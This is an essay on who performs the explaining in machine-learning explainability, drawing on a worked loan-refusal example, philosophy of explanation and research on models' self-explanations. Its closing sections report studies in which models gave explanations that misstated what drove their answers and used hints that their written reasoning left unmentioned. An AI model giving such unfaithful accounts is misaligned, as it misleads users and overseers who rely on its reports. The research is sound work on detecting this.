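# Who is the explainer in machine-learning explainability: the AI system, its tools, or the human designer

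## The parts of a machine-learning explanation and the candidates for its explainer

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Most of its current work concerns machine learning, in which an algorithm fits a program's decision rules to past examples instead of engineers writing them by hand. The result is called a model. Many models are so large that nobody can tell by inspecting them why a given input led to a given output, which is a problem when the output is a diagnosis or a refused loan.

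Designers of expert systems, the rule-based programs of the 1970s and 1980s, already tried to make them explain their conclusions. The abbreviation XAI dates from 2004, as Schwalbe and Finzel recount in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and it spread after the US defence research agency DARPA took it up. The European Union's data protection regulation, in force since May 2018, gave companies another reason to care about explainability.

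Researchers have never agreed on the vocabulary of machine-learning explainability. ISO/IEC's international technical specification *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) finds "a certain terminological inconsistency". Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, found little agreement on what counts as an explanation, and *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of the field, still reports no consensus. Researchers also differ over who or what does the explaining, usually without arguing about it.

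### One refusal, from data to reader

In a simplified example, a lender's model multiplies an applicant's income level, a whole number, by their years in the current job. The lender approves scores of 8 or more. An applicant with income level 2 and three years in the job scores 2 × 3 = 6, so the lender refuses the loan, and the applicant asks why. Real credit models are far bigger, but anybody can check every claim about this one.

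The process that produces the applicant's answer starts with the training data, the lender's records of earlier loans. Somebody decided that those records would include income and tenure but not, say, savings. That decision limits every later explanation, because savings cannot have affected the score.

The model adds the rule and the score of 6. Under that rule, a fourth year in the job would have raised the score to 8, and income level 3 would have raised it to 9. Either change alone would have been enough. None of this appears in the model's output, which is a single number.

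Engineers look for such facts with an explanation method, a separate procedure that computes an account of the model's behaviour. One well-known method, LIME, runs the model on altered versions of the input and fits a simple linear model to the results. Another, SHAP, gives each input feature a share of the output. A score for how much one feature contributed is called an attribution. In the loan case, a method might return one number for income and another for tenure.

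Those numbers depend on how someone set up the method. Measuring how much the applicant's income mattered requires comparing it with another income, such as zero or the average among past applicants, and the attributions can change with the comparison. Similarly, LIME "removes" a patch of an image by painting it a neutral colour such as black, and someone has to choose that colour. According to *Position*, many explanation methods have free parameters whose meaning nobody has specified, so a user who changes one may not know what question the new result answers.

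The two numbers aren't ready to send to a customer until an interface turns them into a chart or a sentence. The interface's designer decides how many factors to show and how to word them. "Short time in current job" and "income too low for time in job" could both come from the same pair of attributions. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025), which treats explanation as a design problem, argues that choosing which aspect of a model to show also affects how people interpret and use what they see.

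An applicant who reads "short time in current job" may conclude that waiting a year would help, which is right, since 2 × 4 = 8. The same applicant may instead conclude that the lender distrusts people who change jobs, which is not part of the rule. Gilpin and colleagues cite the psychologist Ellen Langer's 1978 finding that people accept "placebic" information, reasons with no content, as long as it has the grammatical form of an explanation. An applicant's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that anyone has explained the decision.

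### The basic terms

The explanandum is the thing to be explained, here the refusal of this one applicant. The explainee is the person who receives the explanation. The explainer is whoever or whatever gives it, and this definition leaves open what can qualify.

A post-hoc explanation is computed after the output by something other than the process that produced the output. LIME and SHAP both work this way. Some authors, including Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) in *In Terms of Explainability*, call any explanation post-hoc if it comes after the event, even if it comes from the system that caused the event. A language model that answers a question and then writes out its reasons has given a post-hoc explanation under this broader definition, but under the narrower one it has given a self-explanation, an account of a model's output that the same model writes.

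Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches how the model reached its output. It is easy to confuse with the quality of the model. Gilpin and colleagues describe a heat map that highlights the hospital's name on a medical image as the grounds for a cancer diagnosis. If the model did rely on the name, the heat map is a faithful explanation of a flawed model.

The other is the quality of the reason. A March 2025 ISO/IEC draft of the specification separates a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the decision, from a justification, which is information sufficient to choose that decision whether or not it played any part. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that people without savings often default. That might be a respectable reason to refuse a loan, but it is not a faithful account of this refusal, because the model never had data on the applicant's savings. The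 draft allows an explanation to express either a rationale or a justification, so the lender's statement could still count as an explanation under it.

### The text and the act

"Explanation" can mean a thing, such as the letter the applicant holds, or it can mean the activity of explaining. The ISO/IEC draft takes the first sense and defines an explanation as the result of expressing a rationale or justification in a way humans can understand. The *XAI Handbook* (2021) takes the second: there, explanation is a process of describing facts, and its output gets a name of its own, the explanans. The difference matters for finding the explainer. A text can sit in a drawer with no one attending to it, whereas an activity needs something that carries it out. (Some philosophers go further and treat explaining as a speech act, like promising.)

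In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) gives the fullest account of explaining in this literature, based on a review of work from philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to one another. Miller distinguishes a cognitive process, its product, and a social process. On this account, explaining involves three tasks. The first two, finding the causes of an event and selecting a few of them, make up the cognitive process. The third, conveying the selection so that the explainee has enough information to understand, is the social process.

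Selection is the least obvious of the three, but the loan example shows why it is needed. Miller reports wide agreement that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened rather than something else. If the applicant asks why the lender refused the loan rather than approving it, income and tenure are both good answers, since a step up in either would have reversed the outcome. But suppose the applicant asks why a colleague got a loan when the applicant did not. The colleague has the same income level, 2, and five years in the job, for a score of 10. The rule and the applicant's score are unchanged, but tenure is now the only good answer, because both people have the same income level.

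So something has to determine which contrast the explanation addresses. A loan officer meeting the applicant in person could ask. With an automated letter, somebody decided this long before the applicant applied, by configuring the system to report, for instance, the single largest attribution. The three pieces of work are then done separately. Software finds the causes, a person chose the selection rule months earlier, and a template conveys the result to someone that person will never meet.

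Miller argues that extracting a chain of causes and displaying it to a person is causal attribution, which does not by itself amount to giving an explanation, although the person might use the display to work one out. This is a problem for much of XAI. By that standard, a chart of two attributions leaves the applicant to work out the explanation. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) builds on Miller's scheme and shares its vocabulary but expects less of the explainer, which supplies information while the explainee does the reasoning that picks out the best cause.

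### Who gets the title

In most technical writing, the explainer is software. Leue and colleagues define explainers as "a system or specific parts of a system" that supply explainees with the information they need. Unlike most earlier definitions, theirs allows the explaining system to be different from the system being explained. Their example is a coffee machine in a smart home. Bob orders a coffee at the machine's terminal, gets nothing, and gives up. Later an app on his phone tells him that the order failed because the machine was still cleaning itself. The app is the explaining system, and the coffee machine is the explained one. When the two are the same system, they call it self-explainable.

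That refinement helps in the loan example because it means the scoring model need not be the explainer just because the explanation is about it. The software that computes the attributions and fills in the letter fits the definition better. But the definition does not show that people are not explainers. Leue and colleagues say that explainability could be defined for any entity, and they limit their definition to systems because they are writing requirements for engineers who build systems.

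Schwalbe and Finzel use the word "explanator", rather than "explainer", for the component of an explanation system that provides the explanations. The rest of the system consists of the algorithm to be explained and the human who receives the explanation. Later in the survey, they treat the explanator more simply, as an implemented function that outputs explanations. This definition suits their aim of sorting methods by their inputs, outputs and mathematical properties. But it leaves out the people who chose the function, even though Schwalbe and Finzel hold that building an explanation system should begin with someone working out what the particular use requires.

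Other accounts treat the AI itself as the explainer. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) models explanation as a step-by-step search through what the explainer knows for something that connects with what the explainee already understands. When humans deal with AI, it treats the AI as the typical explainer. Miller also allows the explainer to be a machine. His explainer is an agent that explains its own or another agent's decisions to a person, and he gives the example of an imaginary program that answers questions about why it labelled a picture a spider. The program picks out the relevant difference (a spider has eight legs and a beetle has six) and answers follow-up questions, which is much more than the lender's letter does.

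Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, a framework for describing how explanations come about, places a human analyst between the evidence and the recipient. The analyst, who might be a developer, a domain specialist or an auditor, interprets the evidence available from the data, the model and the output, selects some of it, and gives an account to the recipient through an interface. The recipient then interprets that account, possibly not in the way the analyst intended. Computation supplies what Zhong calls candidate evidence, but running the software does not count as a person interpreting it. On this view, LIME and SHAP are closer to instruments than to speakers, and what Schwalbe and Finzel call the explanator is something the explainer uses.

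Zhong's picture fits a data scientist presenting findings to a credit committee very well, but it fits the automated letter less well because no analyst looked at this applicant's file. The analyst arguably did the reading and selecting for all applicants in advance, when setting up the system, but would then have been giving nobody in particular an account of cases that had not yet happened.

These authors could agree on every event in the chain that produced a refusal letter and still disagree about which link is the explainer, because they use the word for different purposes. Counting their definitions therefore won't settle the question. An argument has to establish what explaining requires and which link meets that requirement.

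### The candidates, and what depends on the choice

The simplest candidate is the model, since its behaviour is what needs explaining and some models now write accounts of themselves. Another is the explanation method, because it computes information missing from the model's output. The human candidates are the designer, who builds the model or chooses and presents the method, and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to decide about applicants. The role may also be shared, if none of these does enough alone to count as the explainer. Or none of them may explain anything, and the applicant may construct the explanation alone from the evidence they provide.

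Suppose the letter gives low income as the reason for the refusal. This reason is incomplete but faithful, since income level 3 with the same three years in the job would have scored 9. The applicant then moves to a better-paid job that raises their income to level 3, and applies again within weeks of starting, with zero years in the current job. The score is now 3 × 0 = 0.

Who, if anyone, owes this applicant an apology depends partly on who gave the explanation. Hulstijn (2026), in *Roles and Relationships*, argues that an agent can play a role such as explainer only if it qualifies, and that once it has adopted the role, its responsibilities and powers are clear. If the lender is the explainer, it gave a customer bad guidance. If the explainer is the model or a software package, the lender can blame that instead, but neither a model nor a package can answer a complaint. Gilpin and colleagues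 observe that auditors trying to settle responsibility need a record of both algorithmic and human decisions, and a letter that mentions only income leaves out the human decisions.

The standard for a good explanation also depends on who the explainer is. If it is the method, the natural test is whether its output matches the model, and "low income" passes. If it is the lender, one would also ask whether the lender chose a cause that this applicant could safely act on, and the letter fails that test.

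## What it takes to be an explainer

The best-developed argument that only people can explain comes from the philosophy of language. When a loan officer says "You haven't been in your job long enough", the officer might be explaining a refusal or might be warning the applicant not to change jobs again. The philosopher J. L. Austin called what a speaker does in saying something, such as explaining or warning, an illocutionary act. He distinguished it from merely uttering the sentence (the locutionary act) and from affecting the listener (the perlocutionary act). If explaining is an illocutionary act, the explainer is whoever performs it, and software may be unable to perform such acts.

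### Achinstein's theory

Achinstein's *The Nature of Explanation* (1983) starts with the act of explaining and treats the explanation as its product. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Theories of Explanation* quotes Achinstein's central condition, that a speaker explains something by making an utterance only if the speaker intends the utterance to make that thing understandable. The speaker must also intend it to do so by letting the listener know that it correctly answers a given question.

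Achinstein defines explaining as an attempt to produce understanding, so an officer can explain a refusal and still leave the applicant confused. An officer who mutters "only three years" over a file, unaware that the applicant is listening, has not explained the refusal, even if the applicant now understands it. Telling the applicant to read a book on credit scoring isn't an explanation either, because it doesn't answer the question.

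The answer must also be informative. "Mr. Pheeper died because Mr. Pheeper ceased to live" explains nothing, and "we refused your loan because you did not meet our lending criteria" explains little more. Which answer is suitable depends on what the person asking wants it for. Someone who asks why the power is off wants the lights back on, and Maxwell's equations won't help with that. Likewise, most refused applicants want to know what would get them a loan.

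The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Achinstein leaves the idea of content too vague, and that it is unclear how an illocutionary act alone could produce knowledge rather than mere belief. The second objection matters for machine learning because a designer with the right intention might still send applicants attributions from a method that misrepresents the model, leaving them with false beliefs. Achinstein's condition helps to identify who is explaining, but it can't replace a test of faithfulness.

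### From the theory to a human explainer

The argument for a human explainer needs three premises:

1. Explaining is an illocutionary act.
2. Only an agent that can intend such an act, or that others can hold to it, can perform one.
3. Models and explanation methods are not agents of that kind.

The premises show only that no machine is doing the explaining. The usual conclusion, that a human must be doing it, also requires the assumption that somebody explained, and in some cases nobody did. For example, the applicant who overheard the officer learned the reason, but nobody explained it to them.

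The claim that explaining is an illocutionary act has many opponents, because theories of explanation often don't mention a speaker. Carl Hempel, who published the first modern theory with Paul Oppenheim in 1948, held that an explanation is an argument showing that the event was to be expected. Its premises state particular conditions and a general law. The loan refusal fits this pattern if we treat the lender's rule as a law of nature. The applicant has income level 2 and three years in the job; the lender refuses everyone whose income level times years in the job is below 8; therefore the lender refuses this applicant. A short program could print such an argument for every applicant, and Hempel's theory doesn't require anyone to intend anything by it.

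The loan example also illustrates a well-known flaw in Hempel's theory. We can validly deduce from the score of 6 and the income level of 2 that the applicant has spent three years in the job, but the score doesn't explain the applicant's job history. Sylvain Bromberger made this objection with a pendulum, whose length we can deduce from its period. Causal theorists such as Wesley Salmon fix the flaw without bringing in a speaker, by requiring an explanation to cite causes. Faye (2019), in *The Pragmatic-Rhetorical Theory of Explanation*, describes a view on which facts and events themselves explain things. On this view, the applicant's short tenure explains the refusal even if nobody mentions it.

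Faye disagrees, and counts explanations as intentional communicative actions. But the two sides may be answering different questions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Achinstein was describing the process of explaining, while traditional theories were concerned with its logic. Hempel wanted a concept of explanation that, like mathematical proof, makes no reference to who is asking. *Peter Achinstein and the Pragmatic Character of Explanation* argues that Achinstein never undermined that concept. That may be right, but someone still has to give an explanation, just as someone has to present a proof to a class. An explanation in Hempel's sense has no explainer, so his theory can't help identify one. The premise still holds if it covers only giving an explanation to someone.

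Theories that define explaining by its effects are harder to dismiss. Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, sort the main philosophical theories by Austin's categories and class those from cognitive science as perlocutionary. On these theories, information explains if it corrects a fault in someone's understanding of the world. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a father hears a wail from the next room, takes it for his daughter's cry and runs to her. He has explained the sound to himself without anyone telling him what it was. By the same standard, an applicant who works out the lender's rule from a chart is both explainer and explainee.

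The effect-based sense of "explain" is a poor guide for an applicant who wants to know whose explanation they got. People do use the word that way, but if causing understanding is enough, then the muttering officer explained the refusal, and a leaked spreadsheet would too.

### Intending an explanation and answering for it

The second premise allows something to qualify as an explainer through its intentions or its accountability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a related distinction between normative accounts of assertion, which make norms essential to asserting, and descriptive ones. Achinstein's condition concerns what the speaker intends. Someone who puts accountability first would say that explaining, like promising, makes the speaker answerable to the listener, who may ask for evidence, object, or insist on a correction.

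The difference shows when a lender gives applicants reasons only because the law requires it. Suppose its compliance department copied the sentences from a competitor, and nobody cares whether applicants understand them. By Achinstein's condition, nobody at the lender has explained anything. But an applicant who discovers that the stated reason was false can complain to the lender, which can hardly reply that it never meant to be understood. If accountability is what matters, the lender did explain, but badly.

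An automated refusal letter can still reflect a person's intention to explain. The person who wrote the template never heard of this particular applicant, but may have intended every refused applicant to understand their own refusal. The writer of a museum label similarly intends to help visitors who will come years later understand what they see.

An explainer may also not have to believe the explanation. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes a creationist teacher who teaches evolution well because she considers it her duty. Her pupils learn the theory from her although she thinks it is false. She intends them to understand it, and her school can hold her accountable for what she tells them. Showing that a language model has no beliefs would therefore not be enough to show that it can't explain.

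### Whether software can perform the act

O'Hara's *Explainable AI and the philosophy and practice of explanation* (2020) comes close to the three-premise argument. Its legal background is Article 22(3) of the EU's data protection regulation, which lets people demand human intervention in certain automated decisions and contest the result. O'Hara argues that explanation is a social practice, an illocutionary act, and a process rather than a text. O'Hara therefore concludes that explanation cannot be computed, although computed accounts are likely to be important inputs. In the loan case, the attributions for income and tenure would be inputs, and the explaining would begin when somebody used them to answer the applicant.

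Computers run processes all the time, including conversations, so the fact that explaining is a process doesn't rule out computation. Thorburn, in *#WebSci20*, a report on a workshop where O'Hara presented the argument, gives another reason, that computation derives its results only from elements inside the system under study. This fairly describes a letter generator that has only two numbers and a score to work with. Its inputs don't include the applicant's plan to change jobs, which made the income-only letter bad guidance. But a chatbot could ask the applicant about such plans.

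WebSci'20's *Explanations for AI*, written by the workshop's organisers, defines a computable explanation as one where explanation criteria from law and governance become rules that an algorithm can process. A lender could easily write such a rule, for instance "state the largest factor in plain English", and a program could follow it. O'Hara therefore has to argue that the resulting sentence is not yet an explanation, relying mainly on the claim about illocutionary acts. The loan example already supports a more modest conclusion, that computed accounts are not enough on their own. The fixed letter in that example can't adjust to the applicant's plans.

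Sovrano and Vitali accept Achinstein's theory and try to program it. They agree that illocution is the difference between answering a question and explaining, but they find it too abstract to build into software, so they redefine it. In their version, explaining means giving pertinent answers both to the question someone asked and to relevant questions they didn't ask. Sovrano and Vitali generate the unasked questions by applying general forms such as why, how, what for and what if to each aspect of the topic. For a page about heart disease, one such question would be "What is angina?" Their software turns a text into a graph of linked facts and uses language models to estimate how well the text answers these questions, which gives a score for how explanatory the text is.

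They predicted that material with a higher score would explain better, and tested this in experiments and user studies with more than 190 participants. The studies used two realistic AI systems, one in healthcare and one in finance. The systems' technology included neural networks and TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP. The results supported the prediction, with p-values below 0.01, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce results this strong.

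This is good evidence that software can measure something that matters to people who need an explanation, but not that it can perform Achinstein's act, because the redefinition replaced intention with coverage. Either can occur without the other. "I overslept" explains a late arrival perfectly well without answering any extra questions, and a medical database could answer hundreds of questions about angina without anyone having tried to explain anything to this patient. Sovrano and Vitali have automated the part of a good explainer's preparation that involves working out what the listener is likely to need, and O'Hara could accept all of this as input to an explanation.

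### Whether machines can assert

A refusal letter explains by stating a cause, so something that can't make statements can't explain in that way. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for an entity to make assertions. Its outputs must have a descriptive function, which means roughly that they serve to represent how things are. The agents it interacts with must also be able to sanction it, because Butlin and Viebahn take assertion to be a social practice with norms.

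On this account, a language model trained only to predict text fails to meet the requirement that its outputs have a descriptive function. If developers then fine-tune it for correctness, or for groundedness (keeping to its sources), its outputs may have a descriptive function, but the model still can't assert because it isn't open to sanction. Much the same would be true of SHAP. Its designers meant its numbers to be descriptive, but an applicant can't sanction an algorithm.

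One could reply that users already sanction chatbots by rating bad answers down. Developers retrain the model in response, which changes its behaviour much as criticism changes a person's. If a sanction only has to correct behaviour, that might be enough. If it has to harm something the offender cares about, such as a reputation, users can only sanction a model that can care about things, and philosophers disagree about whether any can.

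Defenders of a middle position say that chatbots make proto-assertions. They find the considerations on both sides weighty and try to reconcile them by looking at how assertion develops. Small children make something like statements before anybody treats them as fully answerable for what they say. By analogy, a chatbot that discussed a refusal with the applicant, and corrected itself when the applicant pointed out a mistake, might be a proto-explainer. SHAP would not be, since it can't respond to objections. The analogy is also awkward for the applicant, because when small children make mistakes, a parent usually has to put things right.

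Proxy assertion supplies the equivalent of the parent. People and organisations often act through others, as when a jury announces its verdict through a foreperson (Garcia-Godinez 2026, *Proxy Responsibility*). Butlin and Viebahn accept that AI systems can generate proxy assertions on behalf of human agents. Other philosophers go further and argue that some speaking devices are better understood as producing proxy assertions than as speakers themselves. They say a machine's utterance may sound just like a person's and convey the same information, yet still be an assertion by the designers or deployers for whom the machine produces it. On this account the lender explains the refusal, even if no employee saw the letter before it went out.

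That is convincing for a letter built from a template, because somebody at the lender can read and approve every sentence it might contain. It is less convincing when a language model drafts each letter afresh, because the model may give a reason that nobody at the lender would have approved. Human spokespeople sometimes do this too, but they can answer for it themselves. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that proxy accounts can't close the gaps in responsibility that chatbots' speech creates. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, hold that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only where people accept responsibility for them. By this standard, if neither the lender nor anyone else accepted responsibility for the letter, the applicant would have no explainer.

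### Reasons that bind the person who gives them

Committing to a reason can also affect later decisions. Peters (2023), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, argues that people who give reasons for their decisions often go on to regulate themselves so that they think and act as those reasons imply. For example, a loan officer who has told one applicant that three years in a job is too short will feel some pressure to turn away a friend who has only two. Stating the reason makes the officer's later decisions more likely to follow it. Peters is responding to researchers who say that human decision-making is as opaque as any algorithm, and that people who accept simple reasons from one another should therefore accept them from AI as well.

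Peters argues that AI explanation systems lack this feature. SHAP can show that short tenure lowered a score, but that finding doesn't affect the scoring model. An applicant who takes the letter as a commitment could wait a year to reach four years in the job and a score of 8, only to find that the lender has retrained the model and raised the pass mark to 10. The lender could have kept a record of the reasons it had given and checked the new model against them, but then the lender would be the one regulating itself, as the officer does.

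Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, does suggest that opaque models with explanation systems may in principle provide public justifications like those a neuroradiologist gives. The neuroradiologist supports a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease by pointing to plaques on the scan and citing rigorous training and a record of accuracy. The two papers are compatible, because a highlighted scan can be a good reason for one diagnosis without committing anything to treat the next scan in the same way.

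The contrast may not hold for every possible machine. Engineers could have a language model decide on loans and state its reasons, then train it on those statements so that its later decisions fit them. Whether this would answer Peters is open to argument, and depends largely on whether the training changes the decisions or the reasons. The model comes to resemble the officer if its decisions change to fit its reasons, but if its reasons change instead, it only gets better at describing, or rationalising, what it would have done anyway. To tell which had happened, engineers could have the model commit to a new reason and then give it a case where its earlier pattern of decisions would lead to the opposite result.

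People learn from parents and teachers to keep to their reasons, and afterwards they do it themselves, so the fact that engineers trained a model doesn't by itself show that the engineers are doing the regulating. The test is whether, after training, stating a reason changes what the model does next. It could within one conversation, because a language model's earlier words are part of the input for its later ones, but it usually couldn't from one customer to the next unless the developer gave the model lasting memory.

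Sarkar (2024) argues that a language model's explanations of its own outputs have no more authority than any of its other outputs. Training of this kind could give the explanations some authority about the model's future decisions, though not necessarily about how it reached its last one. Peters's objection would then no longer apply to the model, but the model could still fail Butlin and Viebahn's test, because the applicant would have no more power to sanction it than before.

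### Three questions about one letter

Even among the humans, intention and accountability can belong to different parties. The designer may want applicants to understand, while the lender has to answer for the letter. The sociologist Erving Goffman divided the idea of a speaker into roles that fit this situation. The animator utters the words, the author composes them, and the principal is the party they commit to a position. When a spokesperson reads out a statement that a lawyer drafted for a company, the spokesperson is the animator, the lawyer is the author and the company is the principal. In everyday conversation, one person usually has all three roles.

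Goffman was writing about human talk and did not propose applying the roles to an automated loan refusal. Applying them this way shows that "who explains?" can be three questions with different answers.

| Question | Letter from a template | Letter drafted by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what delivers the words? (animator) | The mailing software | The mailing software |
| Who or what chose and worded the reason? (author) | The designer, with the explanation method determining which sentence this applicant gets | Mostly the language model, within the designer's instructions |
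| Whose position do the words commit? (principal) | The lender | The lender |

The scoring model isn't in the table because it has none of the roles. It is what the letter is about.

Separating the questions removes some of the disagreement. Engineers who call a piece of software an explainer may mean that it delivers the reason or helps to select it, which is often true. The argument from illocutionary acts doesn't refute that claim. It is strongest when applied to the principal, because applicants need someone they can hold to the stated reason, and at present that has to be a person or an organisation.

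The argument is weakest on authorship. Sovrano and Vitali's work suggests that software can take over some of an author's preparation, and a language model can write the whole letter. Someone who thinks that authors need the kind of intentions Achinstein describes will still call the model an instrument. That view is harder to defend when the model also makes the decision, because it might then have access to how it reached the decision, which no human author has.

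## The model as its own explainer

The main reason to take a language model seriously as an explainer is that it may have access to how it reached a decision. Reading the rules of a much simpler model is different from receiving an account of a decision, although rules that anyone can read can also seem to make a human explainer unnecessary.

### Models that people can read

A scorecard awards points for facts about an applicant and adds them up. A small decision tree sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions. The rule in the loan example is just as easy to follow, and an applicant who has a copy of it can check the refusal and work out what would reverse it.

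The rule can be said to explain the refusal in the sense that short tenure explains it, whether or not anybody mentions it, but the rule doesn't determine the answer to anyone's question. Whether income belongs in the answer depends on the contrast the applicant has in mind, so somebody still has to do the selecting that Miller counts as part of explaining. If a loan officer does it, the officer is the explainer. If applicants do it themselves, the rule has made the refusal explicable, meaning that they could find an explanation, but hasn't given them one.

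Readability comes in degrees. A tree with ten levels of questions can have 1,024 endpoints, too many to take in, but the path to any one refusal is only ten answers long. The main advantage of a readable model is that people can check explanations against it. For example, anyone with the lender's rule can see that a letter giving low income as the only reason for a refusal leaves out tenure.

Some early programs had readable rules and could report how they used them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, gives the example of MYCIN, a 1970s medical expert system with its own explanation component. MYCIN answered doctors' questions by retrieving the rules it had applied. Its answers matched its reasoning because the same rules produced both.

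A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, not from a list of rules it can retrieve. It writes an explanation the way it writes any other text, by predicting one piece after another. This design doesn't guarantee that the explanation matches the process behind the decision, so researchers have to test whether it does.

### The claim of privileged access

While a language model processes a text, it computes many internal numbers, called activations, which an outsider who sees only the input and output doesn't see. The privileged access hypothesis, as stated in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, is that a model interpreting itself can, with suitable prompting, use internal information that nobody could reliably recover from its behaviour. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) propose and test a version of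 this hypothesis, that a model trained to explain its own computations will do so more accurately than another model trained to explain them.

The comparison is necessary because a model can give the right reason for a decision without any special access to its own workings. Suppose a language model refuses a loan to an applicant who has spent three years in their job, and gives short tenure as the reason. A second model, shown the same file and the refusal, might well guess the same reason, because lenders often care about tenure. If that guess is right, the first model's correct answer is no evidence that it used information about its own workings. To provide such evidence, its explanations have to be more accurate than the second model's.

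A model that came out ahead in that comparison would be the best-informed candidate for explainer. It still might not be able to explain, because explaining depends on intention and accountability as well as information.

Sarkar argued in 2024 that language models lack access to the information they would need to explain their own outputs. When a user asks a model to explain its last output, the model runs again and predicts more text, without examining how it produced the first output. An explanation of the mechanism would have to draw on the training data, weights or activations that produced that output. Sarkar adds that asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may improve the answer, but the explanation still isn't based on the mechanism.

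Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they are exogenous to, or outside, the output they are about. They may be true, and they can help users think critically about an output, but users may mistake them for reports on the mechanism. Sarkar recalls the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing nonexistent cases that ChatGPT had generated. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which answered that the cases were real. Sarkar therefore proposes that chatbots respond to requests for an explanation with a disclaimer that they can't explain their own behaviour, followed by arguments for and against the output.

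The argument depends on what information the model can access. Sarkar's claim about training data is well supported, since a model ordinarily can't look up the records it learned from. However, in a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the computation for each new word draws on activations from earlier words in the conversation, including the words of the model's own answer. Some information about how the model reached its answer may therefore be available when it writes the explanation.

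However, a model's access to its internal states is, by itself, little evidence that it introspects. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) points out that every computation in a language model uses its internal states. For example, a model uses them to classify the sentiment of a text, which people don't usually call introspection.

Sarkar's contrast cases are also problematic. They include LIME as an explanation properly grounded in a model's mechanism, but LIME uses only the model's inputs and outputs, not its weights, activations or training data. If that is grounding enough, the standard must be whether an explanation tracks the model's behaviour, and researchers can apply the same standard to self-explanations.

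### Predicting a model from its own account

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations on the principle that a faithful one should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. The letter that gave low income as the only reason fails by this standard, because readers would expect a higher income to be enough regardless of the applicant's tenure.

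The researchers gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, yes-or-no questions based on seven datasets. The questions included whether a patient had heart disease and whether an employee was likely to leave. Others concerned moral dilemmas in which a vehicle must kill one group or another. Each model gave an answer and an explanation.

A second model, the predictor, then received the original question, the first model's answer and a new case from the same dataset. It predicted the first model's answer to the new case, once without the explanation and once with it. In most of the datasets, the new case differed from the original in at most two features. Allowing two changes makes the test more realistic because features can interact, as income and tenure do in the loan rule. The test used five predictors and 7,000 pairs of cases.

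The score, normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanations deliver:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% of the time with them, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations made predictions less accurate.

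Explanations from all 18 models helped predictors on average, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. The best models' explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors. Nothing in Sarkar's argument suggests that text unconnected to the model's workings would help this much. But any sensible explanation might help a predictor, so Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanation with one that a model from another family wrote for the same answer.

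| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Part of the advantage could come from reasoning that a model wrote out before answering and that outsiders didn't see. However, the Gemma models don't produce such reasoning and still had an advantage, although it was the smallest of the five.

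This is evidence for privileged access, but the effect is small. Explanations from other models gave roughly nine tenths of the benefit, so another capable model that had seen the question and the answer could have written most of what a predictor learns from a self-explanation. The design also can't show that the rest comes from self-knowledge, because every substitute explanation came from a different model family. A model from the same family might have explained the answers just as well.

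Some failures are also worse than the averages suggest. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This was true of 15.1% of explanations from the smallest Qwen model and about 6% to 9% of those from the leading companies' models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Swerving contradicts the stated principle, but both choices are consistent with a preference for sparing women.

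In a task about predicting people's incomes, models gave misleading explanations more often when education or occupation changed between the two cases, while changes of sex, race or age made little difference. This pattern doesn't support the conclusion that models hide their biases. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble putting into words how they used the most relevant facts. Their test gave models no reason to conceal anything, so it can't show how faithful explanations would be if a model had such a reason.

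Given these results, Sarkar's disclaimer seems outdated as a general rule. A chatbot that said it could not explain itself would discourage people from using information that usually helps. It would be more useful to tell them how often its explanations are misleading for the kind of decision they are asking about. That rate would have to be measured on those decisions, since the gain in Mayne and colleagues' study ranged from 6.0% on the moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes.

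### Influences that go unmentioned

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is part of the work that leads to the output, and the user may never see it, so it isn't quite a self-explanation. Developers still read it for evidence of how a model reached its answer.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning fully discloses what influenced their answers. The researchers put hints to the answer into questions and, when a hint changed the model's answer, checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in research of this kind, models used the hints but acknowledged doing so in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

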